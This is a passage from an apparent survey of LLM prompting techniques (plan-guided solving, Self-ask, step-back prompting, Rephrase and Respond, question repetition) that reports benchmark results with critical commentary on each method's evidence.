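St Sauver then altered the plans. The paper reports all differences relative to the score without a plan, 75.6% on GSM8K. The last column below shows them relative to the score with the real plan, 86.9%.

| Text added to the problem | Accuracy (%) | Against no plan | Against the real plan |
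|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real plan | 86.9 | +11.3 | – |
| Real plan, shuffled | 80.0 | +4.4 | −6.9 |
| Random text | 78.2 | +2.6 | −8.7 |
| None | 75.6 | – | −11.3 |
| Real plan, changed numbers | 74.5 | −1.1 | −12.4 |
| Another problem's plan | 71.0 | −4.6 | −15.9 |
| Plausible but wrong strategy | 59.3 | −16.3 | −27.6 |

A plan with the wrong strategy hurt results the most, leaving them well below those with no plan. It may have hurt more than a plan for a different problem because a plan about the wrong people and objects is easier to disregard. Shuffling the real plan kept its vocabulary but lowered the score by 6.9 points, so more than half of the gain from the plan depended on it making sense.

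When a plan's strategy was right but its numbers were changed, the model scored 12.4 points lower than with the real plan and 1.1 points lower than with no plan, so the changes wiped out the plan's whole benefit. St Sauver concludes from the 1.1-point drop that the model follows a plan's strategy but is robust to its numbers, but the 12.4-point drop is evidence against that robustness.

Another of St Sauver's results helps explain this. In the main runs, plans that gave a strategy without numbers scored 85.7%, close to the 87.2% for plans that combined a strategy with key facts. The model evidently didn't need numbers in the plan, but wrong numbers seem to have misled it. For the jam problem, "multiply the jars sold by the price" would be a safer plan than "multiply the 30 jars sold by 4".

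Even good plans caused some errors. With Sonnet's plans, LLaDA solved 71.4% of the problems it had got wrong on its own, but failed 7.7% of those it had got right. St Sauver also sorted 169 of the remaining failures. In 100, the plan was right but LLaDA made a mistake in carrying it out, and in 27 the plan misled it.

The gain also depended on which model wrote the plan. When LLaDA wrote its own plan in a separate call, it scored 74.9%, statistically indistinguishable from its score with no plan. Plans from the small model Llama 3.2 3B lowered the score to 68.8%. In Plan-and-Solve, the model writes its own plan, so the 11-point gain from Sonnet's plans is little evidence of how well that method works. Much of that gain may come from the help of a stronger model.

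#### Ordinary models

St Sauver tested each altered plan only once, and only on LLaDA, so the exact losses may not carry over to models that write from left to right. Those models can build each step on the ones before it, so they may need a plan less. With the same unaltered plans, Llama 3.1 8B gained 5.7 points on GSM8K, about half as much as LLaDA. But the two models gained about the same on MATH-500, so the difference doesn't hold across both benchmarks.

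Self-made plans can hurt ordinary models too. Wang, Ren and colleagues tested four models on their table questions with no plan, with the model's own plan and with a correct plan written by an expert. Three of the models scored 5 to 10 points lower with their own plans than with none. Qwen3-80B, for example, scored 49.3% without a plan, 41.8% with its own and 49.1% with the expert's. The fourth model, which specialises in code, gained 1.9 points from its own plans and 6.2 from the expert's.

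Qwen3-80B scored 7.3 points lower with its own plans than with the expert's because its plans were worse. But even the correct plan didn't beat having none, which suggests that following any plan hurt this model's performance. The format may be part of the reason, since the plans used a fixed set of commands such as SELECT and LOOP, and the model carried out its own plan in a fresh context. Plan-and-Solve lets the model write its plan in ordinary language and carry it out in the same context.

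Wang and Zhang ran the closest test of wrong guidance on ordinary models. They replaced a model's analysis of a problem with the analysis of a different problem. On MATH-500, Qwen3-4B fell from 97.2% to 46.8%, and the three other models lost between 29 and 57 points. Qwen3-4B lost only 0.8 points when the sentences of the right analysis were shuffled, and 3.0 when an empty, generic analysis replaced it. All these losses are relative to the trained model using its own analysis. Wang and Zhang had rewarded the models for making plans that followed the analysis, so a model that had only received a prompt would probably lose fewer points.

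Untrained models can also be misled, to varying degrees. *Unspoken Hints* (Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues, 2025) added wrong answers to problems as hints, attributed to a professor or presented as leaked data. On a set of hard grade-school problems, GPT-4o lost 9.5 points and Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 23.1. On MATH-500, Gemini lost 5.4 points and GPT-4o lost none. A wrong plan differs from a wrong answer because it shapes the work from the start, whereas a model can check an answer against its own result at the end. Early errors are hard to undo even for reasoning models, which lost substantial accuracy in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) after a slight change made their first step wrong.

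A plan can cause a model to skip a step, the kind of error Plan-and-Solve was designed to prevent. *From Plan to Action* (2026) gave programming agents a standard plan without the phase in which the agent reproduces the fault it has to fix. Success rates fell for some models. Two of the models included that phase more consistently with no plan than with the incomplete one.

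## Self-ask: posing follow-up questions along the way

With Self-ask, a model poses a follow-up question, answers it, and only then chooses the next one, unlike in Plan-and-Solve, where it writes the whole plan first. Ofir Press and colleagues introduced Self-ask in 2022 for multi-hop questions, which require a model to combine two or more facts, usually because it needs one fact to find the next.

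### How the follow-ups work

The prompt shows a few solved examples in a fixed layout, then the new question and the line "Are follow up questions needed here:", which the model completes. If it writes "Yes", it poses a follow-up question, answers it, and then either poses another or gives its final answer. The model can answer the follow-ups from memory, or a search engine can supply the answers (Plaat, Wong and colleagues, *Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey*, 2024).

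Suppose the question is in which country the author of *The Remains of the Day* was born.

1. The model writes that it needs a follow-up question.
2. It asks who wrote *The Remains of the Day* and answers "Kazuo Ishiguro".
3. It asks where Kazuo Ishiguro was born and answers "Nagasaki, Japan".
4. It has both facts and gives the final answer, "Japan".

A model that answers at once might well write "England", because the novel is about an English butler and Ishiguro is a British writer.

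Least-to-Most would split this question in the same place, but it lists all its sub-questions before answering any of them. Its second question would have to be "Where was the author born?", while Self-ask can use Ishiguro's name. This hardly matters if one model answers everything in the same context, because the name appears a line earlier. It matters more with a search engine, because the query alone doesn't identify the author.

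The timing also matters when the first answer affects what to ask next. *π-CoT* (Wan, Gong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the Harry Potter books, which mention seven teachers of Defense Against the Dark Arts at Hogwarts. The task is to name the wife of the one who is a werewolf. If the first follow-up produces only the name Lockhart, the next question on a fixed list would be about Lockhart's wife. With Self-ask, the model could instead check whether Lockhart is a werewolf and then try another teacher, though the method doesn't make it do so. Wan and colleagues' own method keeps all the candidates and removes those that fail a later condition.

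On the jam problem, the two methods would produce much the same questions. The problem states every fact needed, so the model can answer the follow-ups by calculating, without recalling facts or searching for them.

### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues designed Self-ask for a specific kind of failure. A model may know who wrote a novel and where that person was born but still get the combined question wrong. The compositionality gap is the share of cases in which this happens, out of all the cases in which the model knows both facts:

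gap = 1 − (both facts and the combined answer right) / (both facts right).

For example, if a model answers both sub-questions correctly for 80 of 100 combined questions but gets 32 of those 80 combined questions wrong, its gap is 40%. The other 20 don't count, so a model that answers few sub-questions correctly can still have a small gap.

Plaat and colleagues report that the gap didn't shrink as the GPT-3 models got larger. Larger models recalled more single facts, but their ability to combine them improved more slowly.

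Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, repeated the test on newer models. Each prompt gave ten input-output pairs followed by a new input. In one task, the input was a book title and the output was the author's year of birth, so *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* should give 1971. They also tested each step separately, from title to author and from author to year. The other three tasks in the comparison across models were finding the capital of the country a park is in, translating a word's antonym into Spanish, and adding 100 to a number and then doubling the result. The comparison used 100 examples from each of the four tasks.

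| Models | Gap (%) |
|---|---:|
| Llama 3, 1 billion → 405 billion parameters | 72 → 39 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion → 32 billion parameters | 74 → 49 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 41 → 31 |
| GPT-4o → o4-mini (reasoning model) | 49 → 18 |

Size helped narrow the gap here, unlike in the GPT-3 test, but it helped less as the models grew. The gap was no smaller for the 405-billion-parameter Llama than for the 70-billion one. The two tests aren't directly comparable, since Press and colleagues used full questions about facts, and two of these four tasks involve no encyclopaedic facts. The reasoning models had up to 2,000 tokens to work in and did better than their ordinary counterparts. It's hard to tell how much of o4-mini's improvement came from reasoning, because OpenAI hasn't published how it differs from its ordinary counterpart.

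More recently, *ImplicitHop* (2026) showed why writing the first answer down should help. It tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with reasoning switched off. The models answered only 37–64% of two-hop questions correctly from memory, although they knew every fact involved. When the prompt stated the facts, under invented names and among 16 irrelevant chains, they got at least 94% right on chains of up to three facts. Once a model has written "Kazuo Ishiguro", the second step starts from a name in the text, which is much closer to the easier task of using facts stated in the prompt.

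Self-ask may also help because a language model processes text through a series of layers. According to studies reviewed in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), a model often retrieves the linking fact, here the author's name, but its later layers don't use it. Writing the name out feeds it back in at the first layer.

Models don't always go through the linking fact, though. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that when a small Llama model translated a word's antonym into Spanish, it showed clear internal traces of the antonym before the translation. But they found no trace of a film's director when the model correctly gave the director's birth year. Such traces were only weakly related to accuracy. If a model can answer a question directly, a follow-up may add little except another chance to make a mistake.

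Some newer models can combine facts without writing out intermediate steps. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year found by adding the atomic number of technetium to 1900. The facts in each question were largely unrelated, which makes shortcuts unlikely. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. These are plain accuracy scores, not compositionality gaps.

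The two higher scores depended on adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. Without those numbers, Opus 4 scored 17% and Gemini 46%. In the control experiment by Wei and colleagues, a row of dots did not help the 2022 models. Some later models seem able to use meaningless extra text to do more processing, so written steps may sometimes help even when their content is meaningless.

### Reruns on newer models

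Plaat and colleagues report that Self-ask beat chain-of-thought by a few percentage points on three sets of multi-hop questions in the original tests. Later results are less favourable.

Zarrinkia, Srinivasan and Thomo (2026), in *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG*, used one of the original prompts with two Llama models on 500 questions from each of three sets. HotpotQA's questions draw on two Wikipedia articles, 2WikiMultiHopQA has a wider mix of question types, and MuSiQue chains two to four simple questions together. Every prompt included about 10,000 tokens of retrieved text, so the models didn't have to rely on memory. The last column is for a prompt without examples that told the model to split the question and then answer each part.

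| Question set | Model | Direct answer (%) | Self-ask (%) | Split first (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HotpotQA | Llama 8B | 67.0 | 57.0 | 75.6 |
| HotpotQA | Llama 70B | 78.0 | 70.0 | 79.8 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Llama 8B | 31.4 | 42.2 | 52.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Llama 70B | 48.8 | 58.6 | 56.4 |
| MuSiQue | Llama 8B | 23.6 | 25.0 | 37.0 |
| MuSiQue | Llama 70B | 35.2 | 46.8 | 38.2 |

Self-ask beat direct answers on two datasets but scored 8 to 10 points lower on HotpotQA. Some of the gains may come from the model attempting more questions. With the direct prompt, the 8B model answered "I don't know" to about half of the questions in the two datasets where Self-ask helped, but to only 12% in HotpotQA.

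Splitting the problem first did better than Self-ask for the small model on all three sets. The large model did better with Self-ask on two of them, including an 8.6-point lead on MuSiQue, which has the longest chains. That would fit the idea that choosing questions along the way helps when there are more steps and the model is good enough to choose well. But the two prompts also differ in their wording and use of examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

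With a search engine, Self-ask did much worse. Wan and colleagues ran it on the same 70B Llama model with keyword search over Wikipedia. It gave the exact expected answer to 19.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 38.8% for a single search using the original question. On the other two sets, it also scored about half as high as the single search or lower, and it used more than three times as many model calls. The difference was similar under a score that gives credit for partial matches, so strict marking doesn't explain it.

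IRCoT, which uses each new sentence of a chain-of-thought as the next search query, scored 40.4% on HotpotQA with about as many searches as Self-ask, so repeated searching isn't itself the problem. The weakness probably lies in the follow-up questions or in how the model used the results. *RISE* (2025) also found, using Llama 3.1 8B, that Self-ask with search did worse than chain-of-thought without search. Both papers introduced rival methods, so there was little reason to tune Self-ask, but the losses are large.

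### When the model lacks a fact

Without search, a follow-up question can only bring out what the model already knows. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* tested how much that helps, using nine models and 1,433 questions from six sets. The researchers checked every split by hand, so bad sub-questions shouldn't explain the failures. They compared three prompts:

- **Direct:** the model gives only an answer.
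- **Assistive:** the model receives all the sub-questions at once and answers them in one response.
- **Incremental:** the model receives each sub-question in a separate call, with earlier answers filled in. It doesn't see the original question until a final call combines the answers.

The study groups Self-ask with the assistive prompt and Least-to-Most with the incremental one, but neither is a close match. In Self-ask, the model writes the questions itself, and it is the incremental prompt that puts earlier answers into later questions.

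The table below gives results for MuSiQue and Bamboogle. Bamboogle is a set of 125 handwritten two-hop questions that, according to *ARBOR* (2026), are meant to be hard for a search engine to answer directly. Each cell lists accuracy in percent for the direct, assistive and incremental prompts, in that order.

| Model | Bamboogle | MuSiQue |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.3 / 39.8 / 48.0 | 9.2 / 16.2 / 16.4 |
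| Qwen2.5-72B | 31.7 / 58.5 / 61.0 | 23.0 / 25.9 / 26.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.5 / 72.4 / 68.3 | 24.5 / 34.0 / 31.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4 / 87.0 / 86.9 | 47.5 / 52.5 / 45.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.6 / 87.8 / 87.0 | 53.9 / 54.3 / 46.1 |

The Llama and Qwen models gained a lot on Bamboogle, but the direct prompt had stopped them from writing any reasoning, so their gains combine the benefits of sub-questions and ordinary chain-of-thought. GPT-5.1 could reason internally before it answered, even with the direct prompt, which may be why it gained so little. The study suggests that the strongest models have already internalised the steps. GPT-5.1 lost 7.8 points on MuSiQue with the incremental prompt, perhaps because it had to answer each sub-question without seeing what that sub-question was for.

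Sub-questions identify which facts the model needs, but they can't supply a fact it doesn't know. One question was when the artist who painted the cover of *The Savage Frontier* was born, so the first sub-question was who painted it. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the wrong artist, Keith Parkinson, and then gave Parkinson's date of birth. The prompts told the models to answer even when unsure, so a guess at the first sub-question became part of the second.

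Guesses should be more likely than known facts to change when a prompt is reworded, so inconsistent answers can reveal guessing. The study had models answer each question both directly and with sub-questions, and replaced the answer with "I don't know" if the two disagreed. GPT-5.1 got 19 of the study's 123 Bamboogle questions wrong when it answered directly. Its two answers disagreed on 14 questions, including 12 of those 19. On MuSiQue, the same check caught 59% of GPT-5.1's wrong answers, but about a quarter of the answers it rejected were right.

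Disagreement doesn't show which answer to trust. For GPT-5.1, both answers were wrong in 67% of the disagreements. The assistive answer alone was right in 15%, and the direct answer alone in 18%, so switching to the assistive answer would not have improved accuracy. The check also misses errors that a model repeats under both prompts, and it uses five to six times as many tokens as a direct answer.

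The signal may not depend on splitting the question either. The researchers asked some models the same direct question seven times and rejected answers that weren't nearly unanimous. They chose the agreement threshold after seeing the results. This method detected errors slightly better than the assistive check for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but much worse for Llama 3.3 70B.

When the direct and self-ask answers are both wrong, the cause may be an ambiguous question rather than a missing fact. One Bamboogle question asks for the area of the most populous city in Punjab. GPT-5.1 answered 159 km² directly and 1,772 km² with sub-questions, which had led it to Lahore. The expected answer was 310 km², and the study lists this as a knowledge gap. But Punjab is both a province of Pakistan, where the largest city is Lahore, and a state of India, where the largest is Ludhiana. The model may have known a correct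 area for a city the question-setter didn't have in mind. Self-ask depends on the question being clear, because the first follow-up can settle on one reading of an ambiguous question without any sign that there was another.

### Asking a broader question first

Self-ask also assumes that a question divides into smaller facts that the model can look up, but some questions are hard because they are already too specific. *Take a Step Back* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of which school Estella Leopold attended between August and November 1954. This question has no obvious smaller fact to ask for, and a source is unlikely to describe those months.

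Step-back prompting has the model ask a broader question first. Here it asks about Leopold's education history, recalls or looks up the answer, and then uses it to answer the original question. In physics, the broader question is which principle applies. If a problem asks what happens to the pressure of an ideal gas when its temperature doubles and its volume grows eightfold, the model first recalls the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, and then uses it to work out that the pressure falls to 2/8, or a quarter, of its original value.

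Step-back prompting leaves the question as it is and adds facts to the context. This helped most with retrieval. On TimeQA, a set of questions about particular periods, Google's PaLM-2L scored 57.4% when it searched with only the original question and 68.7% when it also used the broader step-back question. On the harder half of the set, its score rose from 46.8% to 62.3%.

The advantage was smaller where the model mainly had to reason. On high-school physics questions, step-back prompting raised PaLM-2L's score from 66.4% to 73.2%, but GPT-4 scored 84.5% with step-back prompting and 82.9% with zero-shot chain-of-thought. In chemistry, GPT-4's two scores were only 0.3 points apart. Zheng and colleagues found that more than 90% of PaLM-2L's remaining physics errors came after the model had recalled the principle, so recalling the right principle was evidently easier than reasoning from it.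 These are 2023 models, and the small gain for GPT-4 suggests that stronger models may already recall the relevant principle without being prompted to.

### Knowing when to ask

Self-ask's first step depends on the model recognising that it needs another fact, but Press and colleagues wrote the "Yes" into the prompt themselves for models smaller than the largest GPT-3. Zarrinkia and colleagues did the same for both Llama models. These results therefore show how well those models used follow-up questions, but not whether they could tell when to ask one.

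Some evidence suggests that stronger models are poor judges of this too. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, the researchers also showed GPT-5.1 its own answers and asked if it was sure. On Bamboogle, it expressed doubt about only 7 of its 19 wrong answers. Being unsure of a finished answer isn't quite the same as noticing that a fact is missing, but a model that is confident in a wrong author's name is unlikely to ask a follow-up question to check it.

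## Rephrase and Respond: letting the model reword the question

Even when prompted to split a question into parts, a model can misread the question before splitting it. Rephrase and Respond (RaR) has the model reword the question first and then answer it. *Rephrase and Respond* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) begins with a question that GPT-4 got wrong surprisingly often: "Was Mother Teresa born on an even month?" She was born in August, the eighth month, but GPT-4 sometimes replied that August is odd.

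Allen-Zhu and Li, who devised the question, thought that GPT-4 knew the facts but couldn't reason with them unless it wrote them out first. Deng and colleagues read the model's explanations and found that it sometimes took an even month to be one with an even number of days, which would make August odd because it has 31. A clearer question should fix the problem if misreading is the cause, but if the model needs to write before it answers, rewording may help only because it is a form of writing.

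### One step or two

The one-step prompt is the question followed by "Rephrase and expand the question, and respond." The model writes the reworded question and the answer in a single response.

The two-step version rewords and answers the question in separate calls, which can go to different models. The first call asks for a rewording that keeps all the information in the original. The second call shows both wordings and tells the model to use its answer to the reworded question to answer the original. When GPT-4 reworded a question about Abraham Lincoln's birth month, it specified that months are numbered from 1 for January to 12 for December.

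For the jam problem, the first call might produce this:

> Mara made 40 jars of jam. On the way to the market, 8 of the jars broke. At the market she sold three quarters of the unbroken jars and charged 4 euros for each one. Her sister is 12 years old. How much money did Mara receive for the jars she sold?

The reworded question puts the breakages before the sale, and "the unbroken jars" is harder to misread than "the jars she had left". The sister's age is still there because the model was prompted to keep everything, whereas Self-Polish is meant to remove such irrelevant details. Keeping the original question alongside the reworded one is a second safeguard, in case the rewording leaves out the broken jars.

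### The 2023 results

Deng and colleagues tested the one-step prompt on GPT-4 in October 2023, using between 104 and 369 questions per task. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Bare question | RaR | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Born on an even day? | 54.29 | 93.33 | 39.04 |
| Born in an even month? | 58.10 | 83.96 | 25.86 |
| Born in an even year? | 57.14 | 89.52 | 32.38 |
| Which of two people is older? | 98.44 | 100 | 1.56 |
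| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 84.09 | 85.45 | 1.36 |
| Working out a date | 69.92 | 75.88 | 5.96 |
| Is a sentence about sport plausible? | 79.55 | 84.54 | 4.99 |
| Last letters, two names | 52.05 | 99.09 | 47.04 |
| Last letters, four names | 21.36 | 86.82 | 65.46 |
| Is the coin still heads up? | 74.55 | 99.09 | 24.54 |
| Average | 64.95 | 89.77 | 24.82 |

The exact wording of the instruction mattered little. Four other versions averaged between 87.2% and 89.0%. The gain on CommonsenseQA was three questions out of 220.

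Weaker models gained less from their own rewordings, and GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B, a small open model, did slightly worse with them on the sports task. Some of their rewordings changed the question. In the Lincoln question, GPT-3.5 changed "even month" to "a month with an even number of days", which wrote the misreading into the question. In one date problem, yesterday was April 30 and the model had to give tomorrow's date, which is May 2. Vicuna changed "yesterday" to "today", which makes the answer May 1.

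GPT-4's rewordings of the questions helped Vicuna a little. On five tasks, Vicuna scored 3.6 to 5.0 points higher with them than with its own rewordings. On the two-name letter task, its score rose from 5.45% to 10.45%. It still failed about nine times in ten after GPT-4 had clarified the question, so its main difficulty there was evidently doing the task.

### Clearer wording or room to write

The three tasks about letters and coins account for 55% of the total gain in the table. Deng and colleagues take a large gain as a sign that a question is badly designed, but these tasks are hardly ambiguous. An instruction to join the last letters of four names, for example, has only one sensible reading.

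The sample outputs suggest a simpler explanation, that RaR may help by getting the model to write out its steps. When asked for the last letters of "Beth Joel", GPT-4 wrote only "hel". With RaR, it reworded the request, identified h and l, and joined them correctly. On the coin task, it gave a one-word answer to the original question but tracked the coin through each flip with RaR. Older models had reached similar scores on similar tasks using chain-of-thought without rewording.

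The two-step version doesn't always separate rewording from reasoning, even though the answering model can reply in one word. It answered the coin samples correctly in one word, but GPT-4's rewording of one of them already stated that the first flip turned the coin from heads to tails, which is the first step of the solution.

GPT-4's errors on the birthday questions have more than one cause, even though these questions are the strongest evidence for misreading. When asked if Kanye West was born on an even day, GPT-4 answered no and then added that June 8 "is an even day". It had read the question correctly but answered before writing down the date. In a two-step sample, the reworded question asked plainly about the day of the month, and GPT-4 still answered no for Barack Obama before giving the date as August 4. Other samples do look like misreading, such as the one about Stephen Hawking,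 where the model objected that people don't usually call a date an even day.

Comparing RaR with chain-of-thought can help separate the two causes, since both prompts let the model write before it answers. Deng and colleagues compared them in the zero-shot setting on two tasks, which they picked as examples of chain-of-thought failing. The first task was to fill in the missing first character of 105 Chinese idioms. GPT-4 got 34 right with the bare question, 33 with the step-by-step sentence and 37 with RaR. The second was a test of stereotypes. GPT-4 avoided the irrelevant option 97.7% of the time with RaR, and 84.1% of the time with either the bare question or the step-by-step sentence.

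*Question Tokens Deserve More Attention* (Han, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compares the prompts on three sets of maths problems, apparently with GPT-4. On GSM8K, the bare question scored 92.60%, RaR 94.58%, chain-of-thought 94.91% and Plan-and-Solve 95.17%. Rewording therefore improved on the bare question but not on ordinary step-by-step reasoning, which solved about four more problems. RaR was also slightly behind chain-of-thought on the other two sets.

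The bare question is also an unstable baseline, because some models reason in writing without being told to. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) tested 29 open-weight models on GSM8K. Nearly every answer ran past 16 tokens when the prompt didn't mention showing work, and about a third still did when the prompt ruled it out. The researchers also forced short answers by writing the start of the reply themselves and cutting the model off after a few words. On competition problems, chain-of-thought raised the score of Qwen4-Max, a commercial model tested with its reasoning mode off, by 2.7 points over only asking for short answers and by 16.0 points over forcing them.

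RaR's gain would depend on the baseline in the same way. GPT-4 in 2023 often answered the letter and coin questions in a word or two, which left a lot of room for improvement. A model that already writes out its work has less to gain from any prompt that makes it write.

### Repeating the question unchanged

Repeating the question is a useful control because it adds a second copy without making the wording clearer. *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) proposed RE2, which adds "Read the question again:" and then repeats the question.

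A second copy of the problem may help because most language models process a prompt from left to right, interpreting each word using only the words before it. In the jam problem, the phrase "three quarters of the jars she had left" comes before any mention of broken jars. When the model processes that phrase in the second copy, it can use the whole problem, including the breakages.

The coin task most clearly separates the effect of repeating the question from the effect of letting the model write before it answers. Text-davinci-003 scored 49.8% with the question alone, no better than guessing, and 52.4% with the question repeated. With chain-of-thought it scored 95.6%, and 99.6% when the question was also repeated. Repetition barely helped when the model had to answer at once, so the extra writing probably produced most of RaR's gain on this task.

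Repetition was more useful on date problems. GPT-4o-mini rose from 66.4% to 75.1% without chain-of-thought and from 70.7% to 79.4% with it. Both gains are larger than the 6 points GPT-4 gained from RaR on dates, so part of RaR's gain could come from having a second version of the question, though the models differ.

On GSM8K, repeating the question in a chain-of-thought prompt raised text-davinci-003's score from 59.0% to 61.6% and GPT-4o-mini's from 92.9% to 93.8%. Repeating it in a Plan-and-Solve prompt raised text-davinci-003's score from 55.7% to 58.7%. Scores peaked when the question appeared two or three times, then fell. Xu and colleagues found that Llama 2 became more likely to write the question out again as copies were added, which may explain the drop.

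Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested repeating the entire prompt on seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When they told the models not to reason, repetition did significantly better in 47 of 70 tests and significantly worse in none. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length didn't help, so the gain came from the repeated content.

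Their results also fit the left-to-right explanation. Repetition helped more on multiple-choice questions when the options came before the question, since the model would otherwise process the options without the question as context. The largest gain was on a task where the model is given 50 names and must then return the 25th. Repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy on this task from 21.3% to 97.3%.

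When the models reasoned step by step, the advantage nearly disappeared, with 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties. The threshold for a win was lenient enough that one or two of the 28 tests would pass it by chance. Leviathan and colleagues expected this result because written reasoning often starts by restating parts of the prompt. They note that reasoning models often learn to do this too, so a separate repetition has little to add.

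Repeating only the question, without its context, seems to do much less. In *Asking Again and Again* (2024), GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 answered factual questions that appeared one, three or five times in the prompt, and their scores mostly changed by a point or less. Paraphrases did no better and sometimes lowered scores by 2 to 4 points. The exception was Llama 3.1 without a supporting text, which rose from 24% to 30% on HotpotQA. A short factual question has few details that depend on later words, so the model has less to connect on a second reading.

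### New wording against a second copy

*EchoPrompt* (Mekala, Razeghi and Singh, 2023) compared rewording a problem with repeating it exactly, using code-davinci-002. Few-shot examples showed the model how to reword or repeat the problem before answering. The table gives average accuracy over three sets of arithmetic problems and three parts of DROP.

| Second version | Answer only (%) | With chain-of-thought (%) |
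|---|---:|---:|
| None | 51.5 | 72.5 |
| Exact copy | 58.2 | 75.5 |
| Compound sentences | 57.9 | 76.4 |
| Question moved to the front | 56.3 | 75.9 |
| Short, simple sentences | 58.2 | 75.3 |

An exact copy of the question gave most of the benefit. The best rewording scored about a point higher than the copy with chain-of-thought, and no rewording beat the copy without chain-of-thought. It also made little difference whether the model wrote the second version itself or received it in the prompt. So when the model already uses chain-of-thought, rewording the question seems to matter less than having two versions of it.

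Mekala and colleagues then removed the original and gave the model only the new wording. With chain-of-thought, rewording into compound sentences raised scores by an average of 1.7 points across five of the sets, compared with 4.2 when the model saw both versions. Moving the question to the front lowered scores substantially. On DROP passages about census data, the model scored 48.1% with that version alone, about 70% with the original alone, and 75.3% with both. Some rewordings had lost information that the original supplied. This supports showing both wordings in two-step RaR.

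The same study compared rewording with splitting. With chain-of-thought, rewording questions as compound sentences scored higher than the single-pass version of Least-to-Most on five of the six datasets, including GSM8K (65.9% to 63.2%). Least-to-Most scored higher on the sixth, SVAMP (82.2% to 79.0%).

The zero-shot version was less reliable. Telling code-davinci-002 to "repeat the question and also think step by step" lowered its GSM8K score from 49.3% to 44.6%, while changing "repeat" to "reiterate" raised it to 51.1%. In Han and colleagues' comparison, telling the model only to repeat the question before answering gave a GSM8K score of 85.0%, well below its score with the question alone. The repetition may have replaced reasoning that the model would otherwise have written.

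Han and colleagues did better with a prompt that has the model read the problem step by step, reinterpret each sentence in light of the later ones, and refer back to these notes while solving. It scored 96.66% on GSM8K, 1.75 points above chain-of-thought. They also counted 21 fewer semantic misunderstandings, 9 fewer calculation errors and 8 fewer missing steps. These counts suggest that the prompt reduced misreading, which Plan-and-Solve failed to do, but they don't quite match the accuracy scores. The three reductions add up to 38, while the scores imply only about 23 fewer wrong answers, perhaps because some answers received more than one label.

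### Unfamiliar sentence forms

Copying a question exactly can't help if its sentence structure is the obstacle. In *Syntactic Blind Spots*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) argue that unfamiliar phrasing sometimes causes models to fail by applying a familiar method that doesn't fit the problem.

They first collected the problems that a model got wrong. For each one, they searched the problems the model had solved for the one with the most similar grammatical structure. LLaMA-3 then rewrote the failed problem in the form of the solved one, and the original model tried again. In their example, an opening about Luke spending time at the beach and noticing something about his sandcastles becomes "Luke builds a sandcastle with 4 levels". The table gives the results on GSM8K. The last column is the share of originally wrong answers that rewording corrected.

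| Model | Before (%) | After (%) | Failures recovered (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Granite-7B | 24.0 | 35.7 | 15 |
| Gemma-7B | 37.8 | 46.0 | 13 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.3 | 59.7 | 22 |
| LLaMA-8B | 75.4 | 83.3 | 32 |
| Qwen-7B | 84.5 | 88.9 | 28 |

The weaker models gained the most points, but they also started with far more failures. The two strongest models recovered about 30% of their failures, roughly twice the share for the two weakest. On SVAMP, all five models recovered between 19% and 23%. Awkward phrasing therefore doesn't seem to cause a larger share of errors in weaker models than in stronger ones.

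Williamson and colleagues reworded only the problems the model got wrong and added each recovery to the original score, so the scores couldn't fall even if rewording would have spoiled some correct answers. This is a form of oracle selection, which means choosing the best version of a problem after seeing which one the model answered correctly. Someone using the method on new problems wouldn't know which ones to reword. The paper outlines a fairer test, rewording the most complex quarter of the problems and comparing accuracy before and after, but the researchers didn't run it.

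The test also doesn't show that the familiar form caused the recoveries. Almost any change to the text might turn some wrong answers into right ones, and the test included no free paraphrase for comparison. The sandcastle rewording removed some scene-setting, so it changed more than the grammar. Williamson and colleagues checked only ten pairs by hand to confirm that the meaning had survived, and all ten were pairs the model had gone on to solve.

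They also report that failed GSM8K problems had more complex syntax, measured by a score based on how hard a sentence is to process. The score adds two ratios to a raw count of the nouns, names, numbers and verbs in the problem. The failed problems averaged between 25 and 29, and most of that must come from the count, so the score largely measures length. Longer problems may be harder because they need more steps.

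### When the wording isn't the problem

RaR assumes that the question has one intended meaning, that the model can recognise it, and that every fact needed is in the text or the model's memory. The even-month question fits these assumptions well. GPT-4 could spell out the numbering of the months when told to expand the question, even though it sometimes used a different meaning when it answered directly.

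Rephrase and Respond is poorly suited to ambiguous questions, because the model may settle on a reading the user didn't intend. Deng and colleagues had GPT-4 repeatedly reword a question about an even day, and by the third round it took "day" to mean the day of the month. That was the intended reading, but a model could settle just as firmly on one city when a question about Punjab could refer to either of two. The new wording would at least show the user which reading the model had chosen.

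A faithful rewording can't supply a missing fact, and the instruction to "expand" the question may encourage a model to make one up. When GPT-3.5 expanded a question about whether a footballer scored a touchdown, it added a condition, "a recent game or event", that wasn't in the original.

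## Self-Polish and methods that extract the key facts

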